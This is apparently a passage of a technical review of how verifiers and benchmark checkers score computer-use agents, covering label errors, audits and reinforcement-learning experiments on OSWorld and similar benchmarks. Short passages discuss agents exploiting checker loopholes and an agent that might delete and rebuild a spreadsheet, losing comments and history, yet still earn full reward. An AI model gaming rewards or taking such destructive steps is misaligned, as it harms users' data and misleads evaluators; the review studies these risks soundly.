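Cui and colleagues measured the effect by having people check the labels. They first reviewed every attempt the scripts accepted and found no false positives. Two researchers then reviewed the attempts the scripts rejected. Among Claude Sonnet 4.5's rejected attempts, one found 37 successes and the other found 35, with 34 in common. Where the two disagreed, the script's label stood.

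About 160 of the 361 attempts had a failure label, so roughly one in five of those labels was wrong. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of every verifier:

| Verifier | Accuracy by script labels | Accuracy by human labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL | 73.9% | 79.8% | 5.9 |
| ZeroGUI | 77.2% | 83.7% | 6.5 |
| ProRe | 80.2% | 87.3% | 7.1 |
| VAGEN | 83.1% | 92.9% | 9.8 |

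The eight verifiers in the full comparison kept the same ranking, but VAGEN's lead over ProRe almost doubled, from 2.9 to 5.6 points. Faulty labels understate progress most when a better verifier recognises successes that the scripts miss.

A short formula shows how far such labels can mislead. Let *a* be a verifier's true accuracy, *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and *x* the share of all attempts on which the label is wrong and the verifier is right. Then

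measured accuracy = *a* + *e* − 2*x*

If the verifier is right wherever the label is wrong, *x* equals *e* and the measured accuracy is *a* − *e*. For VAGEN, *a* is 92.9% and *e* is about 9.4%, which gives 83.5%, close to the 83.1% that Cui and colleagues measured. VAGEN must therefore have accepted almost all of the successes that the scripts missed. A perfect verifier would have scored about 90.6% against these labels.

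If a verifier makes the same mistakes as the script, *x* is zero and its measured accuracy is too high, at *a* + *e*. This is a risk for the trained Judge of Wang and colleagues, which learned from OSWorld's scripts and was then tested against them. It may have learned some of the scripts' errors as well as better ways of checking. Its largest gain for the 4-billion-parameter model was on OSWorld, which fits this explanation, but familiarity with the desktop programs would have the same effect. Human labels for the OSWorld attempts would distinguish the two explanations.

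Label errors distort precision even more when the agent is weak. On attempts by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, VAGEN's precision was 61.9% when measured against the scripts and 88.5% against human labels. Almost four in ten of the attempts VAGEN accepted were failures according to the scripts, but only about one in nine had actually failed.

The results for the two agents also suggest that failure labels become less reliable as agents improve. The published figures imply that the scripts missed about 30 successes by UI-TARS and 34 by Claude. These made up 11% of the roughly 280 failure labels for UI-TARS, the weaker agent, and 21% of the roughly 160 for Claude. If a script rejects a fixed set of valid solutions, the resulting wrong labels make up a larger share of all failure labels as real failures become rarer.

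### What the audits cover

The problem extends beyond OSWorld. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 failure verdicts from five benchmarks: OSWorld, WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench. They found that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The evaluator had rejected a success in 16 of these cases, and the task itself was broken in the other seven. Another five cases remained unclear.

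None of the 24 failure verdicts from WorkArena's programmatic checkers was wrong, though a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

The number of errors an audit finds depends on its evidence, because auditors who see too little tend to leave the benchmark's verdict in place. In this audit, two AI judges, Codex and Claude, reviewed attempts with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots reduced the number of wrongly rejected successes found by Codex from 14 to eight, and by Claude from ten to six.

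Sun, Yu and colleagues looked for label errors in the cases where their verifier, Google's VeriCUA, disagreed with the label. There were 81 such cases among 814 recorded attempts from AndroidWorld, OSWorld and WebArena. A model from another family then judged each one without being shown either verdict. It sided with VeriCUA 51 times (63%) and with the label 20 times, and was unsure in ten cases. A second model reached a verdict in 51 cases and sided with VeriCUA in 34 of them.

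This makes disagreements a good place to look for faulty labels, but it doesn't prove that 51 labels were wrong. The adjudicating model was given at most ten screenshots and the agent's own log, so it could miss hidden state or accept a false report. It may also make the same mistakes as the verifier, since both are language models. If a label and the verifier's verdict are wrong in the same way, they agree, so the error doesn't appear among the 81 disagreements.

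Correcting labels only where they disagree with the verifier also makes the verifier look more accurate than it is. Google's VeriCUA accepted 28 OSWorld attempts that were labelled failures. Correcting the roughly 18 of those labels that are doubtful would lower its false-positive rate from 13.9% to about 5.5%. But some of the 173 labelled failures that it didn't accept may also have been successes, and correcting those labels would lower its recall. Cui and colleagues avoided this bias by reviewing every attempt, whatever VAGEN's verdict.

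Dong and colleagues examined only failure verdicts, so their audit can't show how often benchmarks accept bad work. Abrich tested this for WorkArena, whose tasks use the business software ServiceNow. Abrich took correct solutions to form-filling tasks and added a value to a field that the task didn't mention. When the checker ran once, after the form was submitted, it accepted all 36 altered attempts.

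WorkArena tries to detect such changes. A script in the page sets a flag when the agent edits an unrelated field, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. Running the checker after every entry caught extra values that the agent entered first, and those in drop-down menus, but the checker still accepted all eight attempts in which the agent filled in an extra text or reference field last. When Abrich stored the flag outside the page, a repaired checker rejected all 12 altered attempts and accepted all 12 correct ones.

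The same benchmark had no detected errors among the runs it marked as failures and a systematic gap among those it marked as successes. Abrich designed the changes after reading the checker's code, so the results don't show how often agents make them. But they show that we can infer little about what a checker wrongly accepts from how rarely it rejects real successes.

### Testing only on attempts that replay well

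Even accurate labels can give a misleading result if the test leaves out difficult attempts. Researchers who test probing verifiers often recreate each final state by replaying the agent's actions, and they discard attempts whose outcome changes between replays.

Shi and colleagues applied this filter with three replays, which removed only six attempts. Even if IRA had misjudged all six, its accuracy would have fallen only from 86.9% to 85.3%. Wang and colleagues apply a stricter rule that requires six matching replays. An attempt that succeeds in nine replays out of ten has a 53% chance of giving the same outcome six times in a row, and one that succeeds in seven out of ten has only a 12% chance.

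Attempts can be unstable because a page loads slowly, a dialog appears unexpectedly, or a program hasn't finished saving. The screenshot and the stored state are then especially likely to differ, and a probe is especially likely to change something. The filter therefore removes many of the cases where a verifier with access to the machine would be most useful, as well as those where its probes could do the most harm. It could favor either that verifier or a screenshot judge in a comparison, but it would probably make both look more accurate than they are in practice.

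Leaving out hard cases can raise measured accuracy substantially. On OSReward, a set of 1,019 recorded attempts with human labels, Google's VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate overall but only 70.4% accurate on a subset of 284 hard attempts. Without that subset, its accuracy would have been about 94%. The attempts in the subset were hard to judge, but not necessarily hard to replay, so these figures only illustrate how much the choice of cases matters.

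Wang and colleagues checked their trained Judge on unfiltered attempts while it was supplying rewards to an agent. Its verdicts matched the scripts 81.4% of the time, almost the same as the 82.0% on the filtered OSWorld test. The filter may still have mattered. The untrained Judge did better during training (77.8%) than on the test (73.7%), so the training attempts were probably easier to judge in other ways, which could have hidden a drop in agreement from including unstable ones. A fixed test can also miss errors that become common only once an agent learns to exploit them, as happened with Gaia2's soft check.

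## What agents gained from training on these rewards

A verifier that agrees more often with people doesn't necessarily train a better agent. Training uses its verdicts tens of thousands of times, on attempts by an agent that keeps changing. The result also depends on the tasks, the starting model and the length of the run. VAGEN, IRA and Wang et al.'s VeriCUA each tried to separate these factors by training the same agent on different rewards. Most other results come from whole systems, where the reward, the tasks and the model all change at once.

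### One agent, several judges

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a GUI agent, on 6,000 synthetic desktop tasks from AgentSynth. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, with up to 50 steps per attempt, and a judge scored each finished attempt 1 or 0. The researchers repeated this training with different judges, keeping the GRPO settings the same, and tested the resulting agents on OSWorld-Verified.

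The untrained agent completed 22.4% of the test tasks, and training improved it whichever judge supplied the rewards. It reached 34.3% with VAGEN and 30.5% with ProRe. ZeroGUI and FullTrajEval, which use many screenshots from each attempt, produced the next-largest gains. DigiRL, DistRL and WebRL, which use only the last screenshot and at most a list of actions, produced smaller gains.

This order matches how well the judges had assessed attempts by the untrained agent. The table compares them using human labels. The share of failures accepted and the Youden index *J* (recall minus that share) are approximate, because they have to be worked out from the published precision, recall and accuracy:

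| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | *J* | Rank of the trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAGEN | 90.1% | 5% | 0.85 | 1st (34.3%) |
| ProRe | 81.7% | 9% | 0.73 | 2nd (30.5%) |
| ZeroGUI | 79.4% | 10% | 0.69 | 3rd or 4th |
| FullTrajEval | 76.9% | 11% | 0.66 | 3rd or 4th |
| WebRL | 56.2% | 7% | 0.49 | 5th to 7th |
| DistRL | 53.8% | 8% | 0.46 | 5th to 7th |
| DigiRL | 52.9% | 10% | 0.43 | 5th to 7th |

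The three weakest judges accepted failures no more often than ZeroGUI did. Training on their rewards worked poorly mainly because they missed almost half of the successes, and an agent at this level produces few. This complicates the common view that false positives are the main danger in training. CUA-Gym (Wang et al.) cites ZeroGUI's experiments as evidence that false positives destabilise training. Both findings could be right, since every judge in the table accepted fairly few failures, and a more lenient judge might have seriously harmed training.

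The table's figures come from OSWorld-Verified attempts, but the judges gave their rewards on AgentSynth tasks, where their accuracy may have differed.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, lists the same untrained agent at 27.3% with the same 50-step limit, about 5 points above the baseline used for VAGEN. Measured from the official score, VAGEN's rewards would have added 7 points instead of 12. Differences in set-up may explain the gap between the baselines. For example, Cui and colleagues shrank the screenshots to 1280×720. The comparison between judges isn't affected, because all the agents shared one set-up.

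The benchmark's scripts, which reject some valid solutions, also produced the 22.4% baseline score. VAGEN accepts most of those solutions, so by training on its rewards, the agent may have learned some methods that the scripts then marked as failures. If so, the script scores understate what the agent learned.

Better rewards cost more. Each training run needed 96,000 verdicts, which would cost about $6,000 with ProRe and about $1,000 to $1,600 with judges that only read trajectories, at the prices Dai and colleagues reported for phone tasks.

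### A judge in place of the benchmark's scripts

Shi and colleagues tested whether IRA could replace handwritten checkers in training. They trained an agent in three settings and measured its success on OSWorld:

| Training tasks | Reward | OSWorld success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld tasks | The benchmark's scripts | 34.9% |
| OSWorld tasks | IRA | 34.0% |
| Generated tasks without scripts | IRA | 33.5% |

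Running on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, IRA accepted about 80% of successes and 10% of failures on GUI-RewardBench. Even so, training with IRA instead of the scripts lowered the final score by only 0.9 points, or about three tasks. The comparison favoured the script-trained agent, because it was trained on the same rules that determined the final scores.

Two of the settings used OSWorld's own tasks for training, so those scores partly reflect practice on familiar tasks. The agent trained on generated tasks came within 1.4 points of the script-trained one. This result is more useful, because a judge like IRA is mainly meant to reward attempts at tasks that have no script. But the task generator that Shi and colleagues describe writes new instructions for the starting environments of existing tasks. If the training tasks came from it, the agent may have practised on files and applications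 much like those in the test.

The results suggest that the three sources of supervision were about equally good, but they don't show how much the agent learned from any of them, because the comparison doesn't include its score before training. The results may also have come from fairly early in training. Shi and colleagues used a method called DART, and Yutori lists DART-GUI-7B, an agent from DART's developers, at 40.5% with a limit of 30 steps. If the agents started from similar models, there was still room to improve, and a difference between the rewards might have appeared with more training.

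### Rewards from a trained judge

Wang and colleagues used their VeriCUA, whose Judge learns what to check, to train a much smaller agent, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking. The agent trained on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks, and the researchers held back another 74 tasks that involve several applications. The agent made eight attempts at each training task, with up to 30 steps per attempt.

Their measure is Pass@4, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in four attempts. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

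| Reward | Practised tasks (206) | Held-out tasks (74) | All tasks (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | 110 | 13 | 123 (43.9%) |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 (45.4%) |
| VeriCUA with an untrained Judge | 113 | 15 | 128 (45.7%) |
| VeriCUA with a trained Judge | 115 | 17 | 132 (47.1%) |

The trained Judge's rewards gave the best result on both groups of tasks, but the differences are small. The main gain, 5.4 points on held-out tasks, comes from four tasks. Even if the trained agent still solved every task that the untrained one could, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

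Pass@4 may also hide much of what training changed. If the agent's chance of completing a task rises from 50% to 90% per attempt, that is a large improvement for a user, but the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds rises only from 94% to nearly 100%. Pass@4 mainly shows whether the agent learned to complete tasks it had almost never completed before. A single-attempt score could show a larger gain, or a larger difference between the rewards.

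The trained Judge learned from the scripts' verdicts on 280 OSWorld tasks, and the agent's practice and held-out sets also total 280 tasks. If these were the same tasks, the Judge's training included the correct verdicts for attempts at every task the agent practised. In that case, the experiment shows how well such a judge can replace existing scripts, but gives less evidence about how well it would work on new tasks that have none.

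### What a single run can show

Repeated tests of the same agent give different scores. Yutori's entry for UI-TARS-1.5-7B has a standard deviation of 2.1 points over two runs, so the two scores were about 3 or 4 points apart.

If each score varies this much, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of

√2 × 2.1 ≈ 3.0 points

VAGEN's 3.8-point lead over ProRe is only slightly larger than that figure, so one test of each agent isn't enough to establish it. The rise from 22.4% to 34.3% is about four times the same figure and very unlikely to be noise of this kind. With three tests of each agent, a 3.8-point difference would fall outside the usual 95% range. The 0.9-point difference between IRA and the scripts would need about 40 tests of each to fall outside it.

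These estimates are rough because two runs are too few to calculate a reliable standard deviation. They also leave out the variation between agents trained from the same model with the same reward. Measuring that variation requires repeating the training, since further tests of one agent can't show it. Repeated training is expensive, so the largest runs in CUA-Gym used a single random seed.

This uncertainty is less of a problem for Cui and colleagues, whose results rank several judges in the same order as the judges' measured quality. That agreement is better evidence than the difference between any two judges' results. Shi and colleagues need to show that two rewards work equally well, and a small difference between two noisy scores isn't enough to establish that. The scripts could be several points better than IRA, or slightly worse, and the results might look the same.

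### Does a more accurate verifier train a better agent?

In two of the three experiments, more accurate verifiers produced better agents. VeriCUA's trained Judge agreed with OSWorld's scripts most often, followed by the untrained Judge and then, slightly behind, ZeroGUI. The agents trained with them ranked in the same order. IRA seems to be an exception. Measured against the benchmark's own labels, it made many more errors than the scripts, but the agent trained with it was almost as good as the one trained with the scripts.

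The length of training may explain this. Random verifier errors slow an agent's learning, but the agent can still reach the same level eventually. Cui and colleagues trained on each of their 6,000 tasks once, in 750 batches of eight, so their experiment may partly measure how quickly agents learned from each judge's rewards. With longer training, the agents with weaker judges might have caught up.

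Longer training wouldn't correct the effect of repeatable errors. An accuracy figure combines repeatable and random errors, so it may predict the speed of learning better than the final result, although no experiment here has tested this directly.

Accuracy measured before training can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues recorded VeriCUA's verdicts throughout the agent's training. The trained Judge agreed with the scripts more often than the untrained one and rejected fewer successes (4.6% versus 10.0%), but its lead in agreement shrank from 4.2 points in the first half of the run to 3.2 in the second.

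The trained Judge still disagreed with the scripts on 18.6% of attempts. Wrongly rejected successes account for at most 4.6 points of that, so in at least 13 of every 100 verdicts, the Judge must have accepted an attempt that the script marked as a failure. Some of these attempts may have been valid solutions that the script missed. The others were failures that earned a reward, but the agent still improved. The experiment didn't include a run trained on the scripts' rewards, so it's unclear how much more the agent would have learned without these errors.

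### Choosing among attempts without training

A verifier can also help an agent without changing it. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and the system submits one that the verifier accepts. Cui and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting success rate. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success per attempt, *a* the verifier's accuracy on both successes and failures, and *N* the number of attempts. The verifier accepts any one attempt with probability α = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) and rejects it with probability β = 1 − α. If the system picks at random among the accepted attempts, or among all of them when the verifier accepts none, the success rate is

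*P* = (*pa*/α)(1 − β^*N*) + *p*(1 − *a*)β^(*N*−1)

For an agent that succeeds 30% of the time and makes eight attempts, a verifier with 80% accuracy raises success to 62%, and one with 90% accuracy raises it to 77%. With more attempts, the success rate approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted attempts that actually succeeded, so more attempts can't make up for a verifier that accepts too many failures.

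The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every task is equally hard. If the agent always completes 30% of the tasks and never completes the others, choosing among its attempts gains nothing. Selection did help in Cui and colleagues' own test, where VAGEN needed five attempts to match what the other judges achieved with eight. Choosing among several attempts multiplies the computation for every task the agent performs, while training takes a lot of computation once and makes the agent better at its first attempt.

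### Gains in whole systems

The highest scores come from systems that generate their own tasks and checkers. Their developers usually change several other things at the same time, so a before-and-after comparison shows the effect of the whole recipe:

| Agent | Starting model | Training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10,858 | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| CUA-Gym-A17B | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10,858 | 62.2% | 72.6% |
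| EvoCUA-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Tens of thousands | 30.6% | 46.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | Tens of thousands | 41.0% | 56.7% |

All these scores are on OSWorld-Verified. The EvoCUA agents could take up to 50 steps and their starting models up to 100, so the table may understate the agents' improvement.

CUA-Gym provides the clearest evidence that generated checkers can support reinforcement learning at scale. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This left the smaller model at about 53%, slightly below where it started, so its whole gain came from reinforcement learning with the checkers' rewards. It improved most on spreadsheets, tasks that involve several applications, and the code editor VS Code.

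Both CUA-Gym agents also improved on WebArena, whose simulated websites weren't part of the training. The smaller agent's score rose from 40.8% to 44.5%, and the larger agent's from 54.0% to 56.0%. These gains are much smaller than those on OSWorld-Verified, but they make it less likely that the agents only learned to satisfy CUA-Gym's own checkers.

EvoCUA's results depend less on rewards than they appear to in the table. Its developers broke down the larger agent's 15.7-point gain by stage. About 7.5 points came from giving the agent a better set of actions and an initial round of demonstrations. Imitating its own successful attempts added 3.1 points, learning to prefer correct steps to mistaken ones added 3.2, and a second round of both added 1.9. So only about 8 points came from stages that depended on telling good attempts from bad ones. None of those points came from online reinforcement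 learning, in which the agent keeps learning from new attempts as it makes them.

Lv and colleagues' SCALECUA, which starts from Qwen3.5-9B, reached 68.7% on OSWorld and 54.0% on ScienceBoard. After reinforcement learning on fewer than 3,000 tasks, it scored higher on OSWorld than CUA-Gym's 35-billion-parameter agent. However, SCALECUA concentrates practice on tasks that the agent completes about half the time, and its first round of training used a larger pool of tasks. The comparison therefore can't show whether its checkers were better than CUA-Gym's or whether it used its tasks more efficiently.

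Comparing systems doesn't settle whether judges should supply rewards. OS-Helix-27B-RL, whose reinforcement learning used only programmatic rewards, scored 66.44% on OSWorld-Verified. Yutori lists UI-TARS-2, which learned partly from model judges, at 53.1%. But UI-TARS-2 dates from September 2025, and the models available as starting points have improved a great deal since then. A fair test would train the same model on the same tasks, once with each kind of reward.

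### More tasks or better checkers

CUA-Gym trained the smaller model on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, using the same starting point and checking method each time. The run with 12,000 tasks reached the highest score and was still improving at the end, while the other two levelled off closer to the starting score.

This result indirectly favours generated checkers over handwritten ones. Handwritten checkers might be more accurate, but they take so long to write that a project relying on them would probably end up with a data set closer in size to the smallest of the three, which added little.

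None of the three runs collapsed, and the score on OSWorld-Verified didn't fall while the training reward rose. The researchers take this as a sign that their rewards were stable. It also makes a large loophole unlikely, because an agent that exploited one would earn more reward without completing more test tasks. Smaller loopholes could go unnoticed if the agent was also learning useful skills. The researchers could test how much the checkers' quality matters by training on the same tasks with the checkers from before the final filters.

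The researchers also tested whether the variety of software matters. Repeating reinforcement learning for each setting would have required too many resources, so they had the model imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead. Spreading 3,000 attempts over 80 environments instead of 10 helped modestly, and doubling the number of attempts in the 80 environments helped considerably more. They conclude that volume can't replace variety, but their results show a larger benefit from volume, at least when there is already some variety.

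### What the reward doesn't measure

Agents can also change in ways the reward didn't specify. At the start of reinforcement learning, the smaller CUA-Gym agent performed about one action per turn. By the end, it performed 1.4 to 1.9, and its attempts were 33% to 45% shorter at the same level of success. It learned to combine predictable sequences, such as opening the File menu, choosing Export and selecting PDF. It still waited when the next step depended on a network response or an unfamiliar dialog.

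The agents' attempts became shorter, even though the rewards did not directly favor speed. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the step limit, because an attempt that runs out of steps usually earns less than one that finishes. Shorter attempts make both training and everyday use cheaper.

Ignoring how an agent completes a task can also do harm. CUA-Gym's checkers inspect only the final state, so they can't distinguish a clean edit from destructive actions that end in the same state. For example, an agent might delete a spreadsheet and rebuild it with the requested change. If the checker looks only at the cells, the agent earns full reward even if the file's comments or version history are gone. A higher OSWorld score wouldn't reveal the problem, because OSWorld's checkers also work mainly from the final state.

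### How these agents compare with the strongest ones

The agents in the controlled experiments score far below the best agents. On August 7, 2026, the best single model on Yutori's list was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 86.0%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a system that can also run code, had reached 90.2% in July. Lv and colleagues give human performance on OSWorld as 72.4%, about what CUA-Gym's larger agent scored.

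Size doesn't explain the whole gap. Holo3-35B-A3B, a specialised model from the company H, has as many parameters as CUA-Gym's smaller agent but scored 80.4% in April 2026, 18 points higher. That difference is much larger than any between verifiers in the experiments above.

Agents also have less room to improve on OSWorld-Verified than their scores suggest. If a script wrongly rejects some valid solutions, even a perfect agent may score below 100%, and a gain of a few points near the top may only mean that an agent's methods happen to match the scripts. OSWorld 2.0 has far longer tasks and leaves much more room for improvement. When it came out in June 2026, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of its tasks.

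It's hard to tell from the top scores which kind of reward works best, because the leaderboard lists each agent's step limit and whether it could run code, but not how its developer trained it or what judged its attempts. When XLANG introduced OSWorld-Verified in July 2025, it attributed the success of the leading models at the time mainly to large collections of recorded human work. A developer with enough of these recordings could train a strong agent to imitate them before using rewards from any verifier.
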